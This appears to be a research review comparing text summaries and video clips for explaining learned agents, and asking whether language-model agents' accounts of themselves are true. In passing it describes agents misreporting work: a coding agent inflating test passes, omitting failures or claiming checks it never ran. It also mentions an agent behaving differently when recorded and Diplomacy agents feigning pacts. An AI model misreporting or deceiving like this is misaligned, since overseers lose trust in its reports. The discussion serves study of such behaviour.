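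A precision of 0.839 still allows a fair number of errors. A summary with twelve claims would have about two unsupported ones, or four that were only partly right. Admoni and colleagues call this minimal hallucination. They give one example of a claim that every expert rejected, from the summary of the Crossing agent: "The agent frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles." MiniGrid has no action for checking anything. Perhaps the captions mentioned walls at many steps, and the model misinterpreted those mentions as checks by the agent.

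Recall also depends heavily on which expert's list is used. The same summary of the goal-directed agent had a recall of 0.500 against one expert's list and 0.917 against another's, so the experts must have disagreed about what was worth mentioning. A low score may therefore reflect an expert's unusual interests as much as a gap in the model's summary. Scoring the experts' summaries against each other in the same way would show how much agreement to expect between experts.

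The experts also saw less of the agent than the model did, since they watched two minutes of video and the model had all 50 runs. An expert who saw no failures had no reason to write about them, so the model lost no recall by leaving them out. An expert might also reject a true claim about something the video didn't include. The scores therefore measure agreement with people who had watched a short video, which is useful evidence of accuracy but can't settle whether a summary is faithful to the policy.

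### Readers preferred the text but identified agents no better

Admoni and colleagues also recruited 200 people online and analysed the answers of 192. Each watched a two-minute video of either the goal-directed or the short-sighted Unlock agent. They then rated two summaries of that agent, one from SySLLM and one made of HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips. SySLLM's text summary got higher ratings on all eight measures, including clarity, completeness and accuracy, and 75.5% of participants thought it was the better summary for understanding the agent.

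Some of the eight questions favoured text. One was whether the summary gave insights that weren't obvious from the demonstration video, and another was whether the participant preferred the summary to just watching that video. Clips are more video, so they were likely to score lower on both.

Unlock is also a poor test of HIGHLIGHTS, because hardly any moment in it matters much more than the others. A world with lava would have been a fairer test.

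The second task tested what people had learned. Participants saw one kind of summary, either text or clips, and had to pick which of three videos, each about 20 seconds long, showed the agent it described. They did this for all three Unlock agents. Both groups did better than guessing, and they did not differ significantly for any agent.

This doesn't show that the two kinds of summary are equally good. The odds ratios between the groups were 0.58, 0.76 and 1.39, so neither group did better for every agent. A ratio of 0.58 would be a sizeable difference if it were real, and with fewer than 200 people in total, the study could easily have missed a difference of that size.

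For the short-sighted agent, participants who read the text were significantly more confident in their answers than those who watched the clips, but not significantly more accurate. Added confidence like this could be harmful if the summary contains an error, because readers may not notice it, as Zhang and colleagues found with hallucinations.

Picking an agent out of three is also fairly easy. A reader can probably recognise the random agent just by knowing that it behaves aimlessly, without knowing how the others look for the key. Predicting what an agent will do in an unfamiliar room, as Lage and colleagues asked people to do, would be a harder test and closer to what a user needs.

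### Participants thought the text explained why

Several participants liked the text because it seemed to give the agent's reasons. One had noticed the agent turning at apparently random corners and wrote, "The summary explains why." Another felt they had "identified many strategies and code that the agent is using", such as always turning right at a wall.

The summary could not have included the agent's reasons, except by a lucky guess. GPT-4 Turbo received captions of what the agent observed and did, together with its reward. It had no access to the network's weights, or to anything the network computed between an observation and an action. The short-sighted agent may well keep the wall on its right, but no programmer wrote a rule telling it to. The network might have learned to follow walls, or it might just turn right whenever nothing interesting is in view. The two could look the same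 in an ordinary square room. Telling them apart would require a room where they lead to different actions, such as one with a wall only on the agent's left.

The MiniGrid prompt probably encouraged this impression, because it included an instruction to analyse the agent's decision-making processes. Admoni and colleagues wrote a more careful prompt for Crafter, instructing the model to describe what the agent does consistently and not to speculate about why.

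### The captioner decides what a summary can mention

If the captioner leaves something out, the summariser can't mention it unless it guesses. Suppose the Unlock agent sometimes toggles the door without the key, and the captions don't record whether it has the key. Pointless toggles and useful ones then look the same in the captions until the door opens. Hayes and Shah's program has the same problem when a predicate is missing, but the problem is harder to notice here. A program that combines predicates could only answer "sometimes", whereas a language model can fill the gap with a plausible reason.

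The captioner is easy to write for MiniGrid because the program can read the type and position of every object directly from the grid. A robot's camera doesn't provide this information directly. Admoni and colleagues expect that captioners for more complex worlds will need object detection or a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. These captioners can be wrong as well as incomplete. If one sometimes mistakes a shadow for an obstacle, the summariser may report that the robot avoids obstacles that don't exist, and a reader would attribute the captioner's mistake to the robot.

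Roboticists had already worked on robots that could report what they had done. In *Verbalization* (2016), Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso had a mobile robot narrate its routes through a building. Users could choose how abstract the narration was, which part of the route it covered and how much detail it gave. The robot generated the narration from its map and route, so it could mention only what the map contained.

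In *Learning to Summarize and Answer Questions about a Virtual Robot's Past Actions*, DeChant, Akinola and Bauer (2023) trained a system built around a language model to summarise a simulated robot's actions directly from video frames the robot had recorded, without hand-written captions. The system also learned to answer questions about those actions, and what it learned about objects from the questions improved its summaries.

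*REFLECT* (2023), by Liu, Bahety and Song, added sound to the robot's images and turned both into a summary in stages. A language model then used the summary to explain why a task had failed, and a planner used the explanation to correct the failure. Sound matters because the images don't show some events, such as an object falling outside the camera's view.

These three systems describe a particular stretch of activity, whereas SySLLM describes behaviour across many runs. A robot's report of this morning's route may be completely accurate without showing how the robot usually chooses a route.

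### Newer models, and agents whose records are already text

GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, and a current one might not confuse 50 runs with 70 steps. More recent evidence comes from language-model agents. They act by writing messages and calling tools, so their records are already text and need no captioner.

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied how a language model's behaviour changed as it learned to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and often break them. As with SySLLM, they summarised the games in stages. Gemini 2.5 Flash shortened the record of each game from about 50,000 tokens, or word fragments, to about 10,000, then summarised the games in each training batch together. Claude Opus 4.5 read 50 of these batch summaries and proposed 14 hypotheses about what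 had changed. One was that the agent offered pacts to other players while secretly planning to attack them.

Three experts on language models that play Diplomacy rated these hypotheses highly for clarity and helpfulness. Yan and colleagues then tested whether the hypotheses helped three language models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, tell early play from late play. They showed each model one excerpt from the first five batches of training and one from the last five, and asked which came later, once without a hypothesis and once with one. Only 3 of the 14 hypotheses improved the answers significantly.

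Yan and colleagues also generated hypotheses with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into many features, each of which often corresponds to a recognisable concept. They ran it on a separate model that was reading the games, looked for features that became more or less common over training, and grouped similar ones. Of the 29 grouped hypotheses, 26 significantly improved the answers. They tended to concern details of wording, such as the agent correcting itself in mid-thought or adopting the persona of Napoleon.

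The test probably underrates the summariser's hypotheses, because each excerpt was only 250 tokens long, about half a percent of a game. An excerpt that short can show an agent talking like Napoleon, but usually not proposing a pact and later breaking it. However, Yan and colleagues also ran a study with people and concluded that most of the summariser's hypotheses were of no practical use to them, so expert approval was again a poor guide to what readers could do with a description.

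*From Agent Failures to Text Policies* gives another reason for caution. It reports a manual audit of 32 rules that a program had learned from agents' runs, some from compact summaries and some from step-by-step records. Seven were strategies that the evidence supported and the agent could carry out. Nine were plausible but too generic, and sixteen were shortcuts, wrong in meaning or malformed. Writing good advice is harder than writing an accurate description, so the proportions may differ for behaviour summaries. But Admoni and colleagues also got generic statements, and had to revise their prompt several times to get rid of them.

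### Checking a sentence against the record

Admoni and colleagues compare some of the claims in their summaries with the agents' results. For example, they cite the goal-directed agent's 93% success rate and short runs as support for the claim that it turns towards the nearest key or door. But an agent could do equally well by walking along the walls until it bumped into the key. In their table, they also cite a 100% success rate as support for the claim that the Lava Gap agent consistently jumps the gap. MiniGrid has no jump action, so the success rate only shows that the agent got past the lava.

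A direct check would count the behaviour itself. To test whether the Unlock agent turns towards the key, a program could find every moment in the record when the key first comes into view on the left or right, and count how often the agent's next turn is towards it. If this happens in 38 of 40 cases, the summary could include that count, and someone could look at the two exceptions. Each claim would need a precise test, which is easy to write for "turns towards the key" but difficult for "shows good spatial awareness". If nobody can write a test for a claim, it probably doesn't tell the reader much about the agent.

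Admoni and colleagues suggest attaching clips to each pattern in the summary, which they hope would reduce hallucinations. A clip would help with a claim like the one about checking for walls, because the viewer could see that the clip shows no checking. But the reader would still need the count to tell whether a pattern is typical, since a program could find a clip of almost anything the agent has ever done.

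## What words convey about behaviour, and what examples convey

Even a summariser that made no mistakes would leave things out, because some facts about an agent's behaviour are nearly impossible to put into words. Clips also leave things out, but mostly different things.

### Facts that fit into a sentence

The summary "The agent turns towards the key as soon as the key comes into view" applies to every room the agent could be in, whereas a clip shows one room with the key in one place.

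Conditions are even harder to show, although a sentence can express them with the word "only". Suppose a driving agent overtakes only when the next lane is clear for 80 metres. In a clip of it overtaking, the lane is clear, but the road is also dry, the sun is out and the vehicle in front is a lorry. To tell which of these mattered, the viewer would have to watch more clips, including some in which the agent holds back, and notice what changed.

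No clip can show that the Unlock agent never drops the key once it has picked it up. Someone who watches ten clips without a dropped key could infer this, but probably wouldn't unless they were already wondering about it. Frequency is also hard to show. We can report in a few words that the agent succeeds in 93% of its runs, but showing this would take about 14 clips, including one failure, and we would have to tell the viewer that the proportion was meaningful.

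Language can also express purpose. If we read that the driving agent slows down near slip roads to let other cars merge, we can predict that it will also slow down where two lanes become one, even if nobody has recorded it there. But statements about purpose are the riskiest kind, because the agent may just slow down whenever a car appears close beside it.

### Facts that get lost in words

Suppose the driving agent stops at red lights by braking hard, easing off and braking hard again. "It brakes jerkily" is true, but it fits many ways of braking, some much worse than others. An engineer could list the brake pressure every tenth of a second, which would take 40 numbers for a four-second stop, but a passenger would learn more from a video of the stop. Fine spatial detail, such as the line the car takes through a bend or the gap it leaves beside a cyclist, is also easier to show than to describe,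 because it changes continuously with the road and the speed.

Hardly any of this matters in Unlock, where every turn is a quarter turn and every move covers one square. Admoni and colleagues tested SySLLM in MiniGrid and Crafter, which are both grid worlds, so their results give little evidence about how well text can describe an agent that moves smoothly.

Some regularities in behaviour have no name. A driving agent that learned from camera images might slow down whenever low sun produces a certain pattern of glare on wet tarmac. A captioner with no term for the pattern won't record it, but a clip preserves the glare. One viewer might not notice it, but someone who compared twenty such clips could spot what they had in common and name it, and captioners could then describe it in words.

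### Why a short description needs a regular policy

We can estimate how much a short description depends on patterns. Suppose ten yes-or-no features describe each situation, and the agent has four actions and always takes the same one in the same situation. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible situations. Specifying one of four actions takes two bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Writing out an arbitrary policy therefore takes 1,024 × 2 = 2,048 bits.

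A hundred words of English come to about 600 characters, including spaces. By a common estimate, English carries about one bit per character, because readers can largely predict each letter from the ones before it. A 100-word summary therefore carries roughly 600 bits. There are about 2⁶⁰⁰ different summaries of that length but 2²⁰⁴⁸ possible policies, so almost no policy can have its own exact 100-word description.

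Longer summaries become impractical as the number of features grows. An arbitrary policy over ten features takes 2,048 bits, which about 340 words could carry, although a text that used every character so efficiently would read like a code. With 20 features, such a policy takes about 2.1 million bits, or 350,000 words.

A trained agent's policy has patterns. An agent rewarded for opening doors, for example, will usually treat similar situations alike. Suppose two of the ten features are whether the door is ahead and whether the agent holds the key, and one of the four actions is toggling. "If the door is ahead and the agent holds the key, it toggles" has 60 characters, so it carries about 60 bits. It gives the action for a quarter of all situations, and listing those actions one by one would take 512 bits. The sentence is shorter because the policy has this pattern and English has words for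 doors, keys and holding.

Clips depend on regularity as well. The HIGHLIGHTS summaries in Amir and Amir's experiments contained five clips of 40 steps each. In our example, those 200 steps could cover at most 200 of the 1,024 situations. A viewer could work out many of the actions in the rest if the policy were regular, but none if it were arbitrary.

### Faults that occur once in a hundred runs

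A short description usually leaves out exceptions first, and a rare exception may not even appear in the runs the summariser is given. Suppose a driving agent misreads a temporary speed limit in 1% of its runs. If the summariser is given 50 independent runs, the number Admoni and colleagues recorded for each MiniGrid agent, the probability that none of them shows the fault is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. For a fault in 5% of runs, the probability is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.08.

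If a fault occurs in 1% of runs, we need 299 runs to have a 95% chance of recording it at least once. If 50 runs contain no mistakes of some kind, we can say with similar confidence only that the agent makes them in less than about 6% of runs. "Never" in a summary should therefore usually be "not in 50 runs".

A summary can also omit a fault that was recorded. In 50 runs, a 1% fault has a 31% chance of occurring exactly once and only a 9% chance of occurring more than once. SySLLM prompts the language model for recurring patterns, so the model may leave out a fault that occurred only once. A separate request for unusual events might help, and so might reading the runs with the lowest rewards, though some faults don't reduce the reward.

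HIGHLIGHTS has an advantage here because it chooses moments by importance, not frequency. If the agent's own estimates mark a rare moment as critical, one occurrence is enough to get it into the summary. But HIGHLIGHTS can't choose a moment that isn't in the recordings.

### People teaching each other by showing and telling

*Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020) directly compared words with examples by having one person teach another to score points in a simple game. The learner moved a robot around a screen to collect coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points. Circles had positive values, triangles were worth zero, and squares had negative values. Colour determined how many points a circle or square added or took away. Each round lasted eight seconds, enough for the learner to visit one of four clusters of objects. After each round, the teacher either sent chat messages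 or played the same round again while the learner watched.

All the teachers could see what each object was worth, but only some could also see its shape and colour. The others couldn't tell the learner that pink circles were good. The analysis covered 164 pairs and 111 people who played alone. After ten rounds, the pairs had these mean scores, out of a possible 186:

| Teaching method | Teacher sees shapes and colours | Teacher sees only values |
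|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstration | 98 | 105 |

Of the people who played alone, the 56 who saw the objects' values averaged 168, while the 55 who saw only the shapes and colours, as learners did, averaged 59. Messages from teachers who couldn't see the shapes and colours therefore apparently didn't help learners. These teachers instead commented on particular objects or places, such as the best corner, and the learner couldn't apply this in the next round. Demonstrations worked about equally well whether or not the teacher could see the shapes and colours, because a teacher can play well without knowing what the objects look like to the learner.

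When teacher and learner did see the same things, language was more precise than demonstrations. Sumers and colleagues used the objects learners collected in the last three rounds to estimate what they had come to value. Only learners whose teachers could describe the shapes and colours correctly gave extra weight to pink circles, the most valuable objects. Learners who watched demonstrations tended to prefer circles in general. But this precision didn't produce higher scores. Many teachers who used chat mentioned the best objects straight away but said that triangles were worthless much later, if at all.

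A written summary of an agent could fail in the same way as those messages. If a robot relies on laser-scanner readings and the summary describes its behaviour as patterns in those readings, a person who sees only the corridor can't use the summary. A clip of the robot in the corridor would still be somewhat useful.

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Show or tell?*, ran a larger study to test whether the advantage of language grows with the difficulty of what people have to teach. The objects came in two colours and two shapes, and were either solid or hollow. Each of the eight resulting kinds was worth +1 or −1. The simplest rules, such as "blue is good", depended on one feature. Harder rules depended on two, such as "solid pink shapes and hollow blue shapes are good", and the hardest involved all three. Teachers again used either messages or demonstrations. At the end, the researchers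 asked learners for the value of each kind of object.

In the first experiment, with 208 pairs of people, learners gave more correct answers when their teachers had used language, and the advantage was greater for the more complex rules. Those who watched demonstrations tended to settle on a rule that was too simple. For example, a learner who sees the teacher collect mostly triangles may conclude that all triangles are good and nothing else is. The statistical evidence for this difference was weak, though, and everyone struggled with the hardest rules.

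The second experiment, with 568 people, tested why language had done better. The researchers hid the colours, shapes and fills from some of the teachers, which made teaching by language much worse but had little effect on teaching by demonstration. Language had succeeded in the first experiment because a teacher could name a feature, and the name applied to every object in every later round. Without these names, teachers could only point to individual objects, and longer messages didn't make up for the loss.

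Three-quarters of the demonstrations in the second experiment achieved the highest possible score in the round. Most teachers taught by playing well, so their demonstrations resembled ordinary recordings of a well-trained agent. For the harder rules, teachers found this way of teaching easy, but learners found it hard to work out the rule. People watching clips of an agent also have to work out the rule themselves, whereas in a text summary the summariser does it for them.

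### Neural networks that invent their own language

People bring a lifetime of vocabulary to such games, which might be the whole reason language works so well. *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (Yu, Goodman and Mu, 2023) removed this advantage by simulating the teaching with neural networks that started with no shared words. In each game, every colour and shape had a value, and an object's value was the sum of its colour and shape values. The teacher network had access to these values. The student network had to choose the most valuable of three objects using only what the teacher sent.

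A teacher that used language could send up to ten symbols from a vocabulary of 80. The two networks had to develop the symbols' meanings during training. A teacher that used demonstrations sent two examples, each with three objects and the best choice among them. The researchers tested the students on assignments of values that hadn't come up in training.

With three colours and three shapes, demonstrations worked better than language. That allows only 36 ways of assigning the values, and the networks that used language seem to have memorised the ones in their training data. With more colours and shapes, students taught by demonstration did steadily worse, while those taught in the invented language still did fairly well, even with six of each. Yu and colleagues suggest that the number of possible demonstrations grows much faster than the number of general facts worth communicating, such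 as "red is good".

The researchers also tried teachers that had trained on only 5% of the possible assignments. Students taught by language did clearly better than chance, while those taught by demonstration did not, even though the language teacher used just two messages in the run they examined. With so few messages, the teacher can't have been listing exact values, so each message must have carried some general information about which features were good. The advantage of language for complex tasks therefore doesn't seem to depend on words that people already share. It may still depend on shared features, because both networks received the same colours and shapes as inputs.

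These experiments studied people, or simulated agents, teaching each other concepts, not AI systems reporting on their own policies or programs summarising them. The human teachers could see what every object was worth, whereas a summariser like SySLLM has to infer the agent's pattern from a long record. The concepts also consisted of features that are easy to name, which favours language. Sumers and colleagues expect that the balance between language and demonstration may differ for physical skills. They point out that people still teach music, dance, sport and medical procedures by demonstration, although these have large specialised vocabularies. An agent's way of braking is probably closer to these skills than to a concept like "solid pink shapes and hollow blue shapes".

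### What viewers infer from clips

If viewers have to find the pattern in a set of clips, the best clips to show depend on how they look for it. Lage and colleagues simulated two kinds of viewer. One copied the action from the most similar situation, and the other worked out what the agent was rewarded for. The researchers built a summary suited to each kind, then tested both summaries on both viewers. The simulated viewers correctly predicted the following shares of the agent's actions on the nine questions that the researchers later gave to people.

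| Simulated viewer | HIV treatment, matching summary | HIV treatment, other summary | Grid world, matching summary | Grid world, other summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies similar situations | 67% | 33% | 78% | 11% |
| Infers the reward | 78% | 33% | 100% | 22% |

In the grid world, a viewer given a summary made for the other kind of viewer may do no better than the 20% expected from guessing. The clips are accurate and the viewer reasons sensibly, but the clips leave out information that the viewer's way of reasoning depends on.

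A companion paper, *Toward Robust Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019), reports that in simulations of Pac-Man and HIV treatment, some summaries worked much better than others for a viewer they weren't designed for. In the grid world, none did. A designer who doesn't know how viewers will reason can therefore sometimes, but not always, choose a summary that suits both kinds of viewer.

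People's results were less clear-cut. In the HIV task, 78% of participants described choosing the treatment from the most similar patient in the summary. Those given the summary made for that approach correctly predicted 45% of the agent's choices, compared with 33% for the other summary and 25% for guessing. In the grid world, the two summaries led to almost identical results, 38% and 37%. The 20 grid-world participants who said they had inferred the agent's goal were right 66% of the time, and the 11 who said they had copied similar situations were right 27% of the time. These groups were small and their members had chosen their own approach, so the first group may just have been better at the task.

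The participants' comments show that a viewer's interpretation can be very different from the agent's policy. The researchers had told people that the agent in the grid world responded only to the colours of the tiles, but some still concluded that it was trying to reach the centre of the screen. A single sentence, such as "the agent ignores its position", could have corrected this if they believed it more than they had believed the instructions.

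### Clips that contradict what the viewer expects

Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that viewers infer the reward, and choose clips that contradict what those viewers currently expect. Their main example is a delivery robot that loses one point for each step and three points for each patch of mud it crosses. The viewer knows that steps and mud matter, but not how much. Let w_step and w_mud be the points for each, both of which are negative. In the first clip, the robot takes two extra steps to avoid a patch of mud. This is worthwhile only if crossing the mud costs at least as much as two steps:

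w_mud ≤ 2 × w_step

A viewer who has seen this may now think that the robot avoids mud at almost any cost. The next clip therefore shows the robot driving through mud that would have taken four extra steps to avoid. If it crosses one patch on the way, mud can't cost more than four steps:

w_mud ≥ 4 × w_step

Together, the two clips narrow the penalty for crossing a patch of mud to between two and four steps, and the true value is three. To choose the second clip, the program has to simulate what a viewer would expect after seeing the first. The sentence "crossing mud is as bad as three extra steps" could have conveyed the exact value at once, but the viewer would still have to work out the robot's route from it.

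The study analysed results from 212 participants and used three games of this type, with abstract shapes in place of mud and other objects. Compared with an earlier way of choosing clips, the new one raised the share of correct predictions on difficult tests from 37% to 44%, but lowered it on easy tests from 90% to 83%. The overall difference was not significant, and participants found the new clips more tiring. Lee and colleagues suspect that the first few clips were too far from what viewers expected. Lee (2024) concludes in *Making AI Policies Transparent to Humans through Demonstrations* that a clip's difficulty matters as well as how much information it contains, because people have limited capacity to work out what a clip implies.

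The next step was to find out during the lesson what each viewer had misunderstood. Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, divided 204 people into three groups of 68. The first group watched a fixed series of clips. The second also had to predict the robot's route at intervals and saw the correct answer if they were wrong. The third did the same, but after a mistake they also got an extra clip aimed at it and more tests until they got it right. The typical number of clips and tests was the same in all three groups.

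Afterwards, everyone predicted the robot's route in new situations. The researchers measured how much reward the robot would lose by following the person's route instead of the best one. The average loss was 0.42 for the fixed series, 0.29 with tests and corrections, and 0.24 with the full programme. Most of the difference between the full programme and the fixed series came from the harder of two games. The middle group didn't differ significantly from either of the others. Part of the benefit may have come from practice, since the final test used the same kind of task as the tests during the lesson.

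Participants' ratings of how well they understood the robot did not differ significantly between the groups, so the ratings alone gave no reason to prefer the better method.

### Whether text and clips work better together

Words and clips leave out different things, so combining them seems natural. Sumers, Ho and Griffiths propose starting with demonstrations to show the general behaviour and then correcting specific misunderstandings in words. They didn't test this, and in both studies of human teaching described above, each teacher used only one method.

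A direct test would compare people given clips, people given text, and people given both. No study of written behaviour summaries appears to have made this comparison. Admoni and colleagues' participants preferred text to clips, but each had only one of the two in the identification task.

In a study by Zhang and colleagues, students predicted a robot's next move better after watching it and reading an explanation than after only watching it. This suggests that accurate text can add to what people learn from watching, at least for single moves. But nobody read the explanations without watching the robot, so we can't tell from this study whether watching added anything to the text.

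The other partial evidence is a 2020 study by Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, cited by Lee and colleagues, which suggests that people understand a robot's policy better when demonstrations accompany a numerical description of its reward. *Improving the Transparency of Robot Policies Using Demonstrations and Reward Communication* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2025) also examines this combination. People can learn from a description of the reward what the designers wanted the agent to achieve, but they can work out its behaviour from that only if the agent pursues the reward well. For instance, they couldn't tell from the Unlock agent's reward for opening the door that the agent fails in 7% of its runs.

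The words can also come from the viewer. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, showed people some demonstrations in which the robot acted wrongly, and had them correct the actions and explain their reasoning. The results suggest that seeing errors and explaining their reasoning help people remember a policy for longer. A wrong example also shows what the robot would not do, which ordinary clips can't. It needs to be labelled as wrong, however, because a viewer who didn't know would think the robot behaves that way.

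Combining text and clips could also make some mistakes harder to notice. A person who has read that the Unlock agent heads for the nearest key will probably see a clip of it walking to the only key as confirmation. A useful experiment would therefore include some false summaries to test whether clips help people reject them. It would also have to give every group the same time, because people who receive both text and clips might otherwise do better by studying the agent for longer.

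## Whether an agent's account of itself is true

Researchers can only run an experiment with false summaries if they know which ones are false, and how they find out depends on where a summary came from. The Unlock agent's network outputs only six probabilities, so the agent can't describe itself, and a system like SySLLM has to describe it from outside. An agent built on a language model acts by writing text, and it can also write about what it has done. People may therefore have to judge three kinds of account.

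| Account | Example | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| An observer's summary of recordings | "The agent turns towards the key" | Recordings of many runs |
| An agent's report on a run it has just finished | "I fixed the bug and all tests pass" | The text of that run, which the agent can usually still read |
| An agent's statement of how it generally behaves | "I refuse refunds when there is no receipt" | Whatever training left in the network |

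Any account an agent gives of itself can contain errors, omissions and inventions. Suppose a coding agent (a language-model agent that edits and runs software) runs twelve tests and ten pass. If it reports that eleven passed, that is an error. If it reports that ten passed and omits the other two, the report is true, but the user may think the work is finished. If it reports a security check that it never ran, that is an invention.

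Deception is harder to establish than falsehood. An account is deceptive if the agent means it to mislead, which requires some grasp of the truth. A log can show that the report of eleven passes is false, but not whether the agent miscounted or meant to mislead. An honest observer's summary can also be wrong, for example if the agent acts differently when someone is recording it.

People can check an agent's report on one run against the log. A general statement about its behaviour is harder to check because it also covers cases that haven't come up yet. The agent also usually has no memory of its earlier runs, so it can't count, for example, how often it refused a refund. The main test of such a statement is whether it helps people predict what the agent does next.

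### Predicting behaviour with and without the account

An account is simulatable if people who have read it can predict the agent's behaviour in new cases. Researchers test this by comparing how well people predict with and without the account, as Zhang and colleagues did with robots. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) applied a version of this test to language models that explain their own answers. This version, called counterfactual simulatability, measures whether an explanation lets people correctly infer the model's answers to a varied set of related questions (counterfactuals).

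In one example, GPT-4 said it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 said pork belly was not hard to find. The explanation was sensible as a statement about Morocco, but misleading about how GPT-4 answers such questions.

Suppose a language-model agent handles refunds for a shop. It refuses a refund for a kettle and explains, "I refused because there was no receipt." We then write ten similar requests. In six of them the customer clearly has a receipt or clearly doesn't, so the explanation implies an answer. In the other four the receipt is torn or from another branch, and the explanation doesn't settle the matter. If the agent acts as the explanation implies in five of the six clear cases, the explanation's precision is

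precision = 5 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.83

Chen and colleagues also measure generality, which is one minus the average similarity between the cases that an explanation settles. An explanation that settled only requests about kettles would have low generality.

High precision doesn't show that the explanation told people anything new. Suppose readers who know only that the agent refused the kettle predict six of the ten decisions correctly, and readers who also have the explanation predict eight. The gain is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. Since the explanation could have added at most 0.4, we can also express the gain as a share of the possible improvement:

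(0.8 − 0.6) ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 0.5

GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81 to 84% on yes-or-no questions that require several facts. Guessing would get about half of these right, and Chen and colleagues didn't measure how well people would have predicted the answers without an explanation. They did check that the measure could detect false explanations, and precision fell from 83% to 38% when they forced a model to justify the answer it had not chosen.

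People also rated how plausible each explanation was. Their ratings had almost no correlation with the explanations' precision (about 0.02, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Training a model to give explanations that people approve of may therefore not make those explanations any more true of the model.

### Language models gain more from explanations than people do

Newer models' explanations contain some information about how the models decide. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In a typical task, a model decided from a short description whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its decision. Five other language models then predicted what the first model would decide about another patient, whose record differed in at most two features. Both patients came from real data, so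 the cases were medically plausible. The study used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, which covered heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, staff turnover, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas.

Every model's explanations raised the predictors' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11 to 37% of the possible improvement. But for the ten models in a closer analysis, about 6 to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men.

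People may learn much less from such explanations. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to altered yes-or-no questions. Explanations raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Language models made similar predictions about GPT-4 and two other models. With explanations, strong predictors improved by about 15 percentage points and weak ones by about 30.

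Some participants abandoned a correct guess because of a persuasive detail that had no bearing on GPT-4's next answer. The study was small and GPT-4 is an old model, but the results are a reason not to assume that people would gain as much as the predictors in Mayne and colleagues' study did.

### Planting a tendency and asking about it

Researchers can be surer whether a model's account of its behaviour is true if they create the behaviour themselves. They train the model on examples of a tendency without describing it, then ask the model about it. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) reports that Betley and colleagues (2025) did this with broad tendencies such as seeking or avoiding risk. The models could report their new tendencies with significant accuracy, although nothing in the conversation hinted at them.

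Plunkett and colleagues tested whether models could also report numbers. They trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini to make choices on behalf of 100 imaginary characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat. Each character cared about five attributes, and each attribute had a random weight ωᵢ between −100 and 100. The character chose whichever option o had the higher total

ω₁o₁ + ω₂o₂ + … + ω₅o₅

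Suppose only two attributes matter, and Macbeth gives ceiling height a weight of 60 and floor area a weight of −20. Flat A scores 0.9 for height and 0.2 for area, so its total is 54 − 4 = 50. Flat B scores 0.3 and 0.8, so its total is 18 − 16 = 2, and Macbeth chooses A. The models received 50 such choices per character but never the weights. The weights were random, so they could not be inferred from common sense about what people look for in a flat.

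The researchers estimated from new choices which weights the models had learned. They then asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute, in separate conversations where the models couldn't look back at their choices. The models' reports correlated with the learned weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For versions without the training on choices, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01.

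With a correlation of 0.54, the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights, so many of them must have been quite inaccurate. Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to report the correct weights for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, which correspond to about 55% of the variation. According to the paper's abstract, this training also improved the models' reports about preferences that the researchers had not planted.

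A correct report doesn't prove that a model examined its own workings, and *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) describes a simpler possibility. Researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to respond to questions with randomly assigned words. The model could then answer questions such as "What will my first word likely be?", which it had never trained on. It seems to have reused the association between a question and its word when asked about that question. Likewise, training a model to choose high ceilings may also make it more likely to write that high ceilings matter. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether their models introspected.

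This matters little to someone who only needs the report to be true, but more to someone who wants to rely on reports about other behaviour, because an association that happens to carry over in one case may not in another. Planted tendencies are also recent and clear-cut, so success with them doesn't show that a model could report a habit it picked up unnoticed during ordinary training.

### What the agent has access to and an observer doesn't

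The best argument for asking the agent is that it may have information about itself that recordings don't contain. *Looking Inward* (2024) reports that models trained to predict their own behaviour predicted it more accurately than other models trained on the same data. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed too. Mayne and colleagues also found that a model's own explanations were more useful to predictors than those written by another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger.

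Plunkett and colleagues point out that a model could predict its own answer by working it out and then reporting some feature of it. That would give the model an advantage over observers in predicting what it will do, but not in explaining why. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) addresses the harder question of whether a model can learn to describe its internal representations and mechanisms, and whether it can do so better than methods built on other models.

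An observer program with 10,000 recordings can count the refusals, but the agent can't unless someone gives it the recordings. An agent's statement is therefore more useful for suggesting what to look for than for establishing how often something happens. If the refund agent says it is stricter about expensive items, we can check this by sending it pairs of requests that differ only in price.

### Coding agents' reports on finished work

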